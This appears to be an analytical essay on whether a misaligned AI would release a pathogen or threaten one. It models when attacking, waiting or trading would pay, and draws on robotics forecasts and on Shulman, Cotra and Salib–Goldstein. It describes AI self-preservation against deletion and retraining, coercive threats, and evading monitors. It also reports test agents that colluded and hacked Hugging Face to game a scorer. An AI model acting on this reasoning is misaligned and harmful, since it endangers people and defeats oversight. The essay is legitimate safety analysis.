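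*The AI apocalypse myth*, a forum post, gives a popular version of the argument and adds that a suicidal AI would have to fight all the other AIs that wanted to go on existing. One commenter replied that the other AIs would have this reason to protect people only while they needed people too, and noted that Uber tried to develop driverless cars even though it needs human drivers to make money. The post's author eventually agreed that AIs would one day stop needing people, but expected robotics to advance much more slowly than software, and hoped that AIs would treat humanity as grown children treat their parents.

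### A test for self-sufficiency

In *Self-sufficient AI*, METR researcher Cotra (2026) proposed a test for when AI systems no longer depend on people. An AI population is self-sufficient if, after every human suddenly died, it could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely, using the chips, robots, mines and factories it already had. Cotra wanted a more concrete milestone than "artificial general intelligence" because people disagree about whether that has already arrived.

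Her test depends on what people have built as well as on an AI's capabilities. An AI might be capable of running every power station while humans still did the job. If those humans all died, the AI might not be able to build and deploy robots before the power failed. Cotra expects this gap between capability and deployment to be short, because AI companies and chip makers would race to automate their own work. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years. She also expects a period when robots do most of the work and nobody can be sure whether the test has been met, because it is unclear how replaceable the few remaining workers are.

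The work that Cotra describes falls under three thresholds, which an AI could reach many years apart.

| Threshold | What the AI must do without people | What happens if it gets no further |
|---|---|---|
| Maintenance | Keep existing power stations, cooling systems and servers running | It lasts until the spare parts or chips run out |
| Replacement | Make new chips, robots and factory equipment as fast as the old ones fail | It can last indefinitely at about the same size |
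| Growth | Make more than it loses, and find new energy and raw materials | It can expand until it meets physical limits |

Maintenance requires robots that can do a mechanic's job, and those robots also break down. If a robot works for 100 hours between breakdowns and another robot needs 20 hours to fix it, the robots spend a fifth of their working time repairing each other. If each repair took 100 hours, they would have no time left to maintain the power stations.

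Replacing failed GPUs is much harder, although an AI that was willing to shrink could get by with making far fewer than it lost at first. An AI with a million GPUs, 9 per cent of which failed each year, would have to make 90,000 a year to stay the same size. If its factories could make only 9,000 a year, the number of GPUs would fall for decades and then level off at about 100,000, when yearly failures would equal production.

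In a later post on her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra calls an industry *adequate* once machines can produce anything at all in it without people. Farming is heavily mechanized but not yet adequate, because its tractors would sit idle without people. An adequate chip industry might make very few chips, and make them very badly. For an AI to survive indefinitely on such a chip industry, the industries that supply the chipmakers' power, materials and equipment would also have to be adequate, and their output would have to keep up with losses.

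Growth could begin with software, since more efficient code lets more copies run on the same chips. After that, according to Cotra, the AIs would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the chips, and build new buildings and power plants. Over longer periods they might also have to deal with heat and pollution from their own industry. But premise 5 of the argument for a biological attack requires only that the AI can keep running, which it could do by replacing what wears out, without growing. Cotra's test is stricter, so an AI could survive an attack somewhat before it passed her test.

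### Ten years or fifty

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a conversation in the magazine Asterisk, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee give estimates decades apart for when a self-sufficient AI population could exist. Cotra thinks one might exist within five years, and more likely than not will by early 2036. Lee, a journalist who has written about robotics and self-driving cars, puts the chance at under 10 per cent within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he thinks there is a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

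Lee's main reason is that machines spread slowly even when they work. Six years earlier, he had gone to see Starship's wheeled delivery robots, which carried lunch around a university campus at four miles an hour. They worked so well that he wrote that they seemed about to spread everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since, but its robots are still not everywhere. Lee suspects that repairs, the human labour of looking after the robots and thin profits held them back, rather than the lack of a technological breakthrough.

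Lee expects humanoid robots to be harder to develop. A human hand is full of touch sensors and can pick up something fragile without crushing it. A human body can also work for decades and heal its own cuts, whereas a robot that has to go back to the factory every week with a worn-out elbow motor is not worth buying. Even after someone builds a prototype with all of a person's abilities, Lee expects it to take another 10 to 20 years to produce the 100 million or a billion robots he has in mind.

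Cotra replies that thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots already exist, and that they mostly lack intelligence. She thinks the same was true of self-driving cars. If AI systems become much better at learning new tasks, they could do more with imperfect bodies, and many robots would already be available for them to use. She also considers a second route, in which superintelligent systems direct laboratory research and produce tiny self-replicating machines, partly modelled on living things. Lee agrees that enough smart AI would probably find a way, but says it could take decades.

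The lunch robots are weak evidence against Cotra, because her forecast assumes large gains in AI intelligence that Starship's engineers did not have. Lee's point about leftover tasks is harder to answer. He expects companies to automate 95 to 99 per cent of a job with cheap specialised machines and hire a person for the rest. That would be enough for a company, since one worker could then do the work of many, but an AI with no people left would need the remaining tasks automated too. Commercial pressure could therefore bring AI close to self-sufficiency and leave it there for a long time.

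Cotra guesses that it takes tens of millions of people to sustain today's AI systems, and she would like someone to work out the number and track it. She imagines a later stage at which AI directs unskilled workers through cameras and earpieces, and suggests that a few thousand of them might be enough to sustain the AI. Lee thinks that stage could be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything, but he rejects the suggestion that a few thousand workers might be enough, because the jobs are too scattered and a mine in Chile, for example, needs somebody there.

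Cotra cares how many people an AI would need because an AI that needed only hundreds or thousands might find enough willing workers or coerce others. A pathogen could still infect those workers.

### Attacking first and building chip factories later

An AI that could maintain its hardware but not replace it might still think it was ready to attack. Its chips would last for years, so it might need only to be confident that it could build factories for new chips before the old ones wore out.

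If 9 per cent of its chips failed each year, an AI that needed half of them could run for about seven years, and one that needed only a tenth could run for about 24. As a rough comparison, Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories. An AI might learn faster than people do, but it would have no people to help it, and its robots would be wearing out in the meantime.

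AI Impacts doubts that an AI could be confident of managing without people unless it had tested its skills in practice. Most people have hands that could do the work but still need years to learn it, so having robots with perfect hands would not be enough. Suppose that making chips from scratch took 100 separate steps and that the AI was 99 per cent sure of each. If the steps were independent, its chance of getting them all right would be about 37 per cent. At 99.9 per cent each, it would be about 90 per cent. These figures ignore the fact that an AI could usually retry a failed step, which would raise its chances, and they leave out any steps it did not know about, which would lower them.

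Testing could give the AI away. AI Impacts points out that people could much more easily notice an AI making semiconductors or maintaining its own power grid than tell whether it was lying about its aims. But this assumes that such work would look suspicious. AI companies already want more chips than TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer they rely on, can make, so Cotra expects strong pressure to automate chip factories. Engineers would then train AI systems on the unwritten knowledge those systems had lacked. Lee is less sure that automation would pay. He believes that machines already do most of the routine work in these factories, and that people remain there because they know what to do when something breaks.

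If Cotra is right, an AI could gain good reason, in the course of ordinary business, to be confident that AI systems could run without people. By then, many factories would already be automated, so the AI would have less to build later. Confidence without widespread automation would be enough only in a fairly narrow case, when AI systems had done every part of the work somewhere, people still did most of it in most places, and the AI had enough working robots to replace them. Before AI systems had done every part of the work, an attack would depend on untested skills, and an AI might take that risk only if waiting looked worse.

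### Shulman's industrial seed

An AI with one of Shulman's industrial seeds would not need to take over the world's chip factories. In his interview with Patel, Shulman compares a seed to digital storage, which has made it unnecessary to keep a building full of books. Future machines, something like very advanced 3D printers, might do the work of many specialised factories, though less well than today's supply chains.

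A seed that made parts faster than they decayed would let the AI survive, but the AI might recover very slowly. If a seed made new equipment equal to 30 per cent of its stock each year and lost 20 per cent, it would expand by 10 per cent a year and take about 72 years to grow a thousandfold. If it made 100 per cent and lost 20 per cent, thousandfold growth would take about 12 years. Human survivors would have time to raise two or three generations during the slower recovery.

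The seed would also have to make every kind of part it needs. A seed that could make everything except chips would depend on a stockpile of chips, however fast the rest of it grew. The comparison with books is misleading here, because a digital copy of a book gives readers everything they want from it, but the seed would need a working chip factory as well as a complete description of one.

Shulman calls the seed an extreme technological demand and says that with current technology the equipment would have to be very large. To make it smaller, the AI would first have to develop more advanced technology, which would probably require laboratories and factories that people run. The seed is therefore a reason to expect that a very advanced AI could survive without people, but an early AI would still depend on them.

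### Robots in late 2026

The number of humanoid robots is rising fast, but counts differ. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists three for the first half of the year: 19,100 worldwide, more than 22,000 worldwide, and more than 30,000 from Chinese companies alone. Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026) reports nearly 25,000 worldwide, more than five times as many as a year earlier. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (Liao, 2026) reports the highest figure, over 40,000 from China, given by the head of a Chinese industry body. The counts may differ partly because sources define "humanoid" differently.

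Most of these robots do little that would help keep an AI running. ITHome's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026) reports that companies shipped more than 16,000 humanoids in the third quarter, and that most of the growth came from robots that serve the public in places such as parks and shops. AgiBot, the largest maker, expected to have about 1,000 at work in one group of theme parks by the end of the year. Some of its robots load machines and assemble products in factories, but the analysts who counted the shipments say that manufacturing and warehouse uses are still at the proof-of-concept stage. An ninh Thủ đô's *Trung Quốc chiếm hơn 97% lượng robot hình người xuất xưởng* likewise reports that relatively few of the robots do economically valuable work.

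Touch remains a problem for humanoid robots. In December 2025, the founder of a company that works on it told Fortune (2025) that humanoids had "a very, very big hill to climb". City News Service's *Shanghai's AgiBot Claims Over 43 Percent Global Market Share* reports that AgiBot has since announced a robotic hand with touch sensing over its whole surface, which the company calls an industry first. If the claim is true, it answers part of Lee's objection about hands. His objection about durability stands, because shipment figures do not show how long the robots last or what they cost to repair.

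Factories depend far more on older kinds of robot than on humanoids. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for the research organisation Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that manufacturers made about 570,000 robotic arms in 2025, compared with 16,000 humanoids. Output of humanoids has been doubling every six months, compared with about every eight years for arms. Denain and Rivière distrust the humanoid trend because it starts from so few robots and because buyers mostly want humanoids for research or marketing.

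### How fast robot-run industry could grow

Denain and Rivière estimate how many humanoid robots manufacturers could make if robots suddenly became useful for most manual work and demand surged at the end of 2027. They think 1.5 to 3 million a year is clearly achievable by the end of 2030, 5 to 10 million is plausible, and more than 15 million would take unusual luck. New factories take at least six to nine months to build in China and often over two years in the West. The scarcest components are precision reducers, gears that let a small motor lift a heavy limb. Each humanoid needs 20 to 40, and present supplies would limit output to about 500,000 robots a year.

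These rates can be compared with Cotra's guess about how many people AI depends on. If the true number is 30 million, and one robot working day and night could replace three people, an AI would need 10 million robots. At 50,000 a year, roughly the present rate, manufacturers would take 200 years to build them. At 3 million a year, they would take less than four, provided the robots did not wear out and could do every job.

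Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary people manage the expansion, and mostly leave out robots that build more robots. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a self-described rough research note, focuses on that feedback loop and estimates that a robot workforce might at first take about a year to double.

Forethought reaches this figure in two ways. The first starts from American manufacturers, whose yearly output is worth about half as much as their buildings and equipment. If all of that output were new factories and machines, the stock would double in about two years, and Forethought thinks superhuman management could cut this by a factor of two to four. The second starts from a humanoid robot that costs $100,000 and does work worth $240,000 a year, so it would pay for itself in five months. Including the cost of building factories quickly raises this to between one and two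 years, and cheaper labour lowers it to about one. The same appendix ends by suggesting "a few years", so Forethought's estimates are not very settled.

Both calculations start from a working economy. Much of what American manufacturers make, such as food and medicine, isn't used to build factories, and they buy their power and raw materials from other industries. Forethought also expects people to help build the early robots. After a pandemic that killed most of humanity, that help would be gone and many suppliers would have closed, so an AI could not count on doubling its robots every year with what was left. A thousandfold increase would take about ten years if the number of robots doubled every year, but about thirty if each doubling took three years.

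The early part of Forethought's account supports Shulman's point that killing everyone would deprive an AI of the workers who could build its robots. Until robots can do everything, AI systems would direct human workers. Forethought estimates that better direction and more manual workers might together raise physical output about tenfold.

Economists' arguments leave much doubt about whether growth would be this fast. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) reviews nine objections and finds most of them unlikely to be decisive, but concludes that high confidence in explosive growth is unwarranted, partly because of possible physical bottlenecks. A commenter on *The Industrial Explosion* argues that Forethought may have underestimated how long solar-powered factories would take to copy themselves, even at their fastest. That objection applies to the later stages of growth, when Forethought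 thinks doublings might take days or weeks. An AI that only wanted to survive without people would not need to grow nearly as fast.

### The order of events in *AI 2027*

In the worse ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, American and Chinese AI systems negotiate an apparent peace in 2029 while secretly reaching an agreement that serves neither country. Robots then take over more and more of the economy, until it no longer needs people. The AI releases a bioweapon only in 2030, when the robots' industry begins to spread into areas that humans control, and the robots keep building afterwards.

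The AI Impacts argument does not rule out an attack in this order, because before anybody dies the AI can replace what the attack would break. People build the robots themselves, believing the AI is on their side, much as in Shulman's account of an AI that waits.

The scenario's dates are less plausible than its order of events. Denain and Rivière's plausible range for production in 2030 is 5 to 10 million humanoid robots a year, even with a surge in demand at the end of 2027. At Forethought's initial growth rate, a robot workforce would double every year, growing only eightfold between the end of 2027 and the end of 2030. The scenario therefore requires superintelligent systems to speed up construction well beyond either estimate, which Kokotajlo and colleagues assume they could. If they could not, the same events might happen later.

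By the time the AI in this story attacks, people can no longer stop it. It kills them because they are in the way of its factories, a reason closer to Yudkowsky's remark about atoms than to premise 2.

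## When a biological attack would pay

The AI in *AI 2027* releases its pathogen only once robots can do the work that people used to do. Waiting is risky, since people might discover the AI, shut it down or replace it with a newer model in the meantime. An AI might also get more by working with people than by fighting them. A simple calculation helps to compare these choices, although nobody knows the true values of its inputs.

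### Attacking, waiting or cooperating

Suppose an AI wants control of the world's resources, and call the value of that control V. Failure is worth nothing. If the AI attacks now, it has to defeat human opposition (probability p0) and then survive without the people it has killed (probability s0). Attacking is therefore worth:

p0 × s0 × V

If it waits T years, both probabilities may rise, to p1 and s1, as people build more robots and hand more work to AI systems. But each year there is a probability h, the risk of waiting, that someone stops the AI first. Waiting is therefore worth:

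(1 − h)^T × p1 × s1 × V

Cooperating is worth C, the AI's outside option, which is whatever it could expect to gain by trading with people.

Here is an example with invented numbers. An AI that still depends on people has a 50 per cent chance of defeating them, but only a 5 per cent chance of surviving afterwards, so attacking now is worth 0.025V. In five years both chances would be 90 per cent. If the AI runs a 20 per cent risk each year of not lasting to the next, it has about a one in three chance of lasting five years, and waiting is worth about 0.27V, more than ten times as much as attacking now. A secure deal worth 0.3V would be better than either.

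If the other numbers stayed the same, an immediate attack would be the better option only if the risk of waiting exceeded about 50 per cent a year. That threshold is lower if the wait is longer or if the AI already has a fair chance of surviving without people.

| Length of the wait | Yearly risk that makes attacking now better, if s0 is 5% | The same, if s0 is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 82% | 44% |
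| 5 years | 50% | 21% |
| 10 years | 29% | 11% |
| 20 years | 16% | 6% |
| 50 years | 7% | 2% |

Cotra and Lee's disagreement about robots therefore affects this choice too. If self-sufficient AI is about ten years away, as Cotra thinks likely, a dependent AI would do better by attacking at once only if it faced a risk of at least 29 per cent each year. On Lee's median estimate of 50 years, a 7 per cent risk would be enough. Slow progress in robotics keeps an AI dependent on people, but it also makes a patient plan harder to complete. An early attack is worth only 0.025V in either case, but it can be the better option on the longer timescale because waiting is worth even less.

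An AI could wait a year and then decide again whether to attack. With a 20 per cent risk, waiting another year is better than attacking now if the AI's chance of success grows by more than a quarter in that time. In the example, the chance roughly doubles every year, from 2.5 per cent to 81 per cent, so the AI keeps waiting. At 81 per cent, the chance can't grow by another quarter without passing 100 per cent, so the AI attacks. This assumes that people would still be a danger to the AI by then.

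### Too early or too late

Once robots run the mines, factories and power stations, whoever controls the robots already has most of the power. Shulman told Patel that if no AI acts prematurely, people will have built everything needed for the takeover to be "just immediate". The risk of waiting would then fall close to zero, because anyone who discovered that the AI was misaligned could do little about it. If an AI in this position had a 95 per cent chance of getting what it wanted by quietly carrying on, it would be a mistake to launch a biological attack with an 81 per cent chance of success.

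The argument that an AI would use a pathogen faces a dilemma, because an early attack would very likely destroy the AI too, and a late one may be unnecessary.

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt expects less powerful AIs to kill a larger share of people during a takeover, because they would find it harder to be sure of winning otherwise. But a less powerful AI is also likely to have fewer robots, so the AIs that stand to gain most from mass death would also tend to be the least able to survive it.

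A biological attack could benefit misaligned AI systems during a period when they no longer needed people but people could still stop them. For example, if AI systems could run all of civilian industry by 2036 but did not control the world's armed forces until 2038, then for two years they could survive without people while still facing human armies and nuclear weapons. If they gained control of the armed forces first, there would be no such period.

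Shulman's account suggests that the period would be short. He expects rival countries to automate their industry and armies quickly for fear of falling behind, and he points out that AI-run factories could produce military equipment soon after anyone decided to make it. But governments might be more careful about automating their armies than their factories. That caution would be sensible because it would keep people able to resist, but it would also prolong the period in which an AI had a reason to attack them.

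Even in that period, the AI would use a pathogen only if it preferred one to its other options. By then it would have many robots, and Greenblatt notes that killing fewer people might help it keep human allies for a while. It might also threaten to release a pathogen without doing so.

### Why an AI might not wait

Shulman lists three risks of waiting that might lead an AI to act before the robots are ready: rival AIs, replacement by a later generation, and discovery.

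Rivals matter because only one AI, or one alliance of AIs, can take over. If an AI had seven rivals, each with a 10 per cent chance per year of taking over first, its risk of losing to one of them would be about 52 per cent a year (1 − 0.9^7), just above the threshold in the five-year example. Each rival could make the same calculation, so AIs could move early because they fear that others will.

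But rivals also make an attack less attractive. Shulman compares disunited AIs to lions with neighbouring territories. A lion that fights its neighbour may die, and even if it wins, it has removed only one of many competitors, while the lions that stayed out are unharmed. A pandemic would be worse for all the AIs than such a fight, because it would also take away the workers the others relied on. The other AIs would have good reason to warn people about the plan, which would lower its chance of success.

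Replacement is more predictable than discovery, because developers routinely retire old models. A model that expected to be retired within months might prefer a 2.5 per cent chance of success to none. But it would lose little if the next model had the same aims, and Shulman expects AI systems to help design their successors. Suppose developers replaced their models every year, and each new model had a 70 per cent chance of sharing the old one's aims. Those aims would have about a 17 per cent chance of lasting five years. Before accounting for other risks, waiting would still be worth about 0.14V, more than five times as much as attacking now.

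Shulman thinks misaligned AIs would find it harder to hide a conspiracy than any human conspirators in history. In training, human judges would give high scores for evidence of a conspiracy, which would push the AIs to reveal one. The AIs might also have to write convincing plans for putting down an AI rebellion. If he is right, waiting to attack could be very risky for them while people still control the training process. If AIs gained control of the software that monitors them, people would see only good results, and the risk would drop sharply.

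The risk of discovery is a weaker reason to attack early than it seems. A closely supervised AI would have to prepare the attack under that supervision, and the preparations would probably leave more evidence than doing nothing. So whatever raises h also tends to lower p0. An AI that could hide the preparations could probably hide its aims too, and then it would not need to attack early.

### Impatience

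An AI might also act early because it cares less about results far in the future. In the calculation, this impatience has the same effect as extra risk. If an AI values any result 38 per cent less for each year it has to wait, that discount and the 20 per cent risk of waiting together make attacking now slightly better than waiting five years.

Greenblatt nevertheless argues that most versions of impatience make takeover less likely. A takeover takes time, so an impatient AI would value the eventual control less and be more willing to accept a deal from people. The same numbers support this. If the AI needed two years to gain control after an attack, the attack would be worth only about 0.01V to it today. An offer of slightly more than 1 per cent of V, delivered at once, would be better for it than attacking or waiting. A patient AI would require 27 per cent.

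This works only if someone makes the offer. If C is zero, impatience instead favours the reckless attack over the patient one. Greenblatt's argument is therefore much less reassuring if people cannot make and keep deals with AI systems.

The size of the offer also depends on how much the AI values part of what it wants. The calculation assumes that half the resources are worth half as much as all of them, but an AI might value resources the way people usually value money, where a second million dollars matters less than the first. If an AI needed four times the resources to be twice as satisfied, a guaranteed 7 per cent of the world's resources would be about as good to it as a 27 per cent chance of getting all of them. An AI that could reach its aim only with complete control would not accept any smaller share.

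### The case for trade

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026), a law professor and a philosopher, propose raising the value of cooperation by giving AI systems the legal right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies already can. The proposal requires AI systems to respond to incentives, but not to be conscious.

The analysis begins with a game between people and a misaligned AI of roughly human ability. Each side can attack or ignore the other, and the payoffs are illustrative. An attack by people includes shutting the AI down or retraining it, and an attack by the AI includes anything that stops people from pursuing their goals.

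| | People ignore the AI | People attack the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **The AI ignores people** | 3,000 each | AI 0, people 5,000 |
| **The AI attacks people** | AI 5,000, people 0 | 1,000 each |

The AI does better by attacking, whether people ignore it (5,000 against 3,000) or attack it (1,000 against 0). The same is true for people. In this situation, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma, both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have got 3,000 each if neither had attacked.

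The people in this game have ordinary commercial motives. A company whose AI shares 40 per cent of its goals would rather have one that shares 80 per cent, so it will want to replace the system. Salib and Goldstein think governments would side with the company if the AI resisted, so the AI would have a reason to fight people in general, not only its owner.

Their payoffs do not fit a biological attack by an AI that depends on people. If winning and surviving is worth 5,000, an AI with a 2.5 per cent chance of doing both can expect only 125 from attacking people who leave it alone. It would do much better to leave them alone too, so dependence is a strong reason not to start a fight. But the company's incentives have not changed. If an AI expects its owner to delete it, attacking gives it a very small chance of survival and not attacking gives it none, so dependence is not a strong reason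 to accept deletion.

Punishment would not deter an AI that already expects deletion, because it has nothing more to lose. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that a simple promise not to delete AI systems would work. People could not convincingly commit to keeping the promise as the systems became more powerful, and it would benefit the AI only at people's expense.

Trade can benefit both sides. In one example, a buyer values some goods at 6 and could pay 3 for them, while the seller values them at only 1. But each is afraid to go first in case the other gives nothing back. A contract solves the problem because a court can make whoever breaks it pay. In the same way, people could give an AI computing power to use as it liked, and it could develop a vaccine for them in return.

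A contract between humans and AIs not to destroy each other would be useless, since no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack. Salib and Goldstein instead rely on many contracts, each small enough for a court to enforce. Together, these could make peace worth more to each side over the years than anything it could seize today.

People would need to have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that an AI could gain from hiring people even if it were better than them at everything, because of what economists call *comparative advantage*. Suppose an AI could spend an hour either on maintenance or on research worth $100, and a person would need two hours to do the same maintenance. The AI would gain by paying the person anything less than $50 an hour and doing the research itself. The argument fails if the AI is short of something people need to stay alive, such as energy,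 and could earn more by using it than from people's work.

A biological attack would destroy this trade by killing the workers. Even an AI with a robot workforce might lose something from that, so the gains from trade could protect people for some time after the AI could survive without them. It is hard to say how long, because robots might become so cheap that hardly any human work would be worth paying for.

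### How much a war would destroy

Salib and Goldstein also explain why two sides that gain nothing from trade might still prefer a settlement. Suppose a war would destroy 20 per cent of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning what is left. Each can then expect 40 per cent from fighting. Any settlement that gives each side more than 40 per cent is better for both, and they can divide the 20 per cent that war would have destroyed.

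A weapon that leaves machines intact makes the settlement worse for people. Suppose a self-sufficient AI has a 90 per cent chance of winning and a pathogen would destroy only 2 per cent of what it values. If it attacks, it can expect about 88 per cent and people can expect about 10 per cent, which leaves only 2 per cent to bargain over. The two sides could still agree to peace, but people would keep only about a tenth of the world's resources, and a slight misjudgement by either side could prevent an agreement.

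Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI would have little reason to cooperate if it had cheap weapons that devastated people, left resources untouched and gave nobody time to respond. A pathogen matches much of that description, which makes it an awkward case for their theory. But a disease takes weeks to spread, which would give people time to destroy things the AI wanted. Salib and Goldstein suggest preparing an emergency system that could cripple production of the most advanced chips. Using it might do only modest harm to people, since most ordinary computing does not need those chips, but could do great harm to an AI.

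If an AI still depends on people, a biological war would destroy most of what it was fighting for, far more than the estimated 20 per cent.

### Objections to relying on trade

The most serious objection is that rights could help an AI prepare for conflict. It could earn money and spend it on computing power, robots or influence until it no longer had reason to cooperate. Salib and Goldstein take this danger seriously, but they think rights are much more likely to reduce the risk than to raise it. They argue partly that conflict is practically certain without rights, so at worst rights would delay it.

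The calculation at the start of this section casts doubt on that reason. A dependent AI without rights might not attack soon, because it would do better to wait. Salib and Goldstein grant in a footnote that delay is valuable to an AI as long as it can still strike first. If the AI would have waited anyway, the effect of rights depends on how they change the wait, and they might make it safer. If the risk fell from 20 to 5 per cent a year because people no longer tried to shut the AI down, waiting five years and then attacking would be worth 0.63V, about twice the 0.3V from the secure deal. The AI could also trade peacefully for those five years before attacking, so cooperation has to remain the better choice every year, not only in the year when people offer it.

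Salib and Goldstein would therefore attach duties to the rights they propose for AI systems. The systems could not improve their own abilities without human oversight, buy weapons, or invest in political influence, and they would have to report how they used their computing power. They would have no right to copy themselves freely. They would also have no general right to privacy, because wars often start when each side misjudges the other's strength. These rules would help only if people could detect violations, and the same ability to detect them would make waiting risky for an AI without rights.

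People and AI systems might also disagree about who would win. Leonard Dung argues that misaligned AI will try to disempower humanity because doing so is useful for a wide range of goals. In an online discussion of his paper, one commenter objected that war is usually more wasteful than trade, even between parties with no goals in common. Standard economic models assume that strangers care nothing for one another, but do not generally predict that they will fight. Another commenter replied that each side refuses any settlement worse than what it thinks it could win by fighting. An AI might put its chances at 99 per cent while people put theirs at 50 per cent. Their expected shares of whatever survived the war would then add up to 149 per cent. No settlement could satisfy both unless they expected the war to destroy about a third or more of everything.

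People disagree about their chances in human wars too, and most countries are at peace most of the time. But people have centuries of human wars to learn from, and there has never been a war with an AI.

The same commenter doubted that an AI could convince people it would not take everything once it was stronger, perhaps gradually through fraud, persuasion or blackmail. The commenter compared people who consume a great deal and produce little to landlords after communist revolutions, who often lost their property or their lives. The problem affects the AI too, because people who expect it to betray them later have a reason to shut it down now, so C in the model is no longer secure. Waiting to attack would be better for the AI than a deal worth 0.3V if the deal had less than about an 88 per cent chance of lasting and the AI got nothing when it failed.

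Dung's reply in the discussion was more cautious than his paper's conclusion. He found it plausible that a single, well-coordinated agent with no concern for people would take control if it were powerful enough. Without those assumptions, he thought the outcome was hard to predict.

### An attack that would not pay

The reasoning so far applies to an AI that compares its options correctly and chooses the best one. Real systems may be less careful, judging by the only large case in which AI systems attacked an outside organisation on their own initiative.

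In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), whose three investigators included Greenblatt and Cotra, describes what led to the attack. OpenAI had given the agents a hacking test in which some tasks were impossible by mistake. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another began to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

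The agents wanted only a passing score, and they hoped to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it. METR found that they knew the attack was outside their task and unethical, but joined in because they thought it would help the group. The investigators report no attempt to gain lasting control over people. They did not examine whether the agents would have done something much more harmful in other circumstances, so the incident is not evidence that the agents would have been willing to kill.

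The incident is better evidence about how AI agents weigh costs and benefits. The agents already had a way to produce the correct answers, but they believed that the scorer would also check how they had got them. They attacked another company to get around this check, which, as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had not set up. An AI that overestimated its chance of surviving a pandemic could make the same kind of mistake, with far worse results.

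Some agents also risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. This fits Shulman's expectation that AI systems might care little about the survival of any single copy. For such a group, the risk of waiting is the chance that people stop the whole group, which may be much lower than the chance that they switch off any one member.

However, an AI with a narrow aim, such as a high test score, would have little use for a pathogen. A disease takes weeks or months to spread, so it could not help with a task that ends within days. An AI that wanted something for decades would need to survive the attack. But an AI that cared only about the next few months, perhaps because it wanted to prevent its own retraining, might get what it wanted from a pandemic before its hardware failed. For that AI, s hardly matters, and the usual objection that it would be killing itself does not apply.

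Even if an attack would be a bad choice for almost every AI, one might still launch an attack and kill people, and this becomes more likely as the number of AI systems grows. If 100 different systems considered an attack and each had an independent 1 per cent chance of badly overestimating its prospects, there would be about a 63 per cent chance that at least one did. Greenblatt makes the related point that with many rogue AIs, it is more likely that one of them would benefit from mass death. He adds that failed attempts to take power could also kill many people.

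## Using a pathogen as a threat

An AI that would not survive a pandemic could still gain by threatening to start one. If people gave in, nobody would fall ill, the power stations would keep their staff, and the AI would get at least part of what it wanted. *Coercive leverage* is power gained in this way, by threatening harm and offering to withhold it. Unlike an attack, a threat lets people choose whether to comply.

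### Brute force and coercion

The economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, distinguished brute force, which is taking what you want, from coercion, which is making someone give it to you. Brute force works against weeds and floods as well as armies, but coercion works only on someone who can feel pain or has something to lose, and who can avoid the harm by giving in. Isegoria's *The instruments of war are more punitive than acquisitive* reproduces one of his examples, from the American frontier. Soldiers who hunted down Comanches to exterminate them used brute force, while those who raided villages to make the Comanches behave used coercion, though the suffering might have looked much the same.

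An AI could use the same pathogen for brute force or for coercion. It could kill the people who might order a shutdown, or threaten a pandemic to stop them from giving the order. For the threat to work, the AI would need those people alive and in charge. In a passage that the Stimson Center quotes, Schelling writes that the power to hurt is "most successful when held in reserve". An AI that had to carry out its threat would usually have failed to get what it wanted.

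For a threat to work, people have to believe that the AI can and would carry it out. They also need to know what it wants and expect that complying will keep them safe. *Coercion Theory* (2020), an introduction for military practitioners, describes coercion in Schelling's sense as a violent kind of communication about intentions and commitment. A government that misunderstood the threat could therefore provoke an attack by accident, for example if it did not know whether the AI objected only to a shutdown or also to routine retraining.

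For a threat to work, somebody also has to be able to accept its terms. Nobody can surrender for humanity the way the Dutch commander-in-chief surrendered for nearly all his country's forces in 1940. Suppose 20 governments could each destroy the AI's data centres, and each had an independent 5 per cent chance of refusing its demands. There would be a 64 per cent chance that at least one refused. The AI could not easily punish that country alone, because a contagious disease would spread to the countries that had complied.

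Making the threat credible is even harder. Schelling observes that inflicting suffering gains nothing directly, so once people had refused the AI's demand and begun the shutdown, a pandemic would not reverse their decision. But he argues in *The Art of Commitment* that a threat can work even if carrying it out would hurt the one making it, as long as the other side believes it. For example, drivers on busy streets stop for pedestrians who step out against the lights, although the pedestrian would be hurt far more in a collision.

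Schelling adds that a country may deliberately acquire the intention to fight, so that others believe it would fight. An AI might do this more literally than a country can, by changing its own aims so that it wanted to retaliate. But for the threat to work, people would have to learn of the change and believe it, and they would have good reason to distrust an AI that had already deceived them.

### Shulman's case for an AI with leverage

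Shulman told Patel that an AI able to kill most people in the world would be "playing at the level of the superpowers". Governments negotiate differently with a country that could destroy them than with a criminal. If governments discovered that their AI systems were misbehaving, they might plan to destroy the server farms, but Shulman thinks they would hesitate if the AI had shown it could kill most of their citizens.

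The AI might at first demand only that people leave it alone while it builds robots that can survive without humans. It would be trying to deter people, which means stopping them from doing something. Making people do something, such as hand over their weapons, is usually harder, because they have to act and everyone can see them give in. A government could satisfy Shulman's AI just by continuing to postpone the shutdown.

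Patel objected that governments would recognize the AI's aim and rather lose most of their population than lose all power. Shulman answered that they would be choosing under uncertainty. They could die now, or accept the demand and perhaps catch up later. The AI might promise to treat people well, and governments would have difficulty telling whether the promise was sincere.

Shulman says that the threat "on its own" would give the AI a lot of influence and hold off many countermeasures, but he does not claim that it would be enough for a takeover. He treats it as one of several tools, along with cyberattacks, persuasion and offers of technology. His answer to Patel assumes that refusing means death, which depends on whether the AI would carry out its threat.

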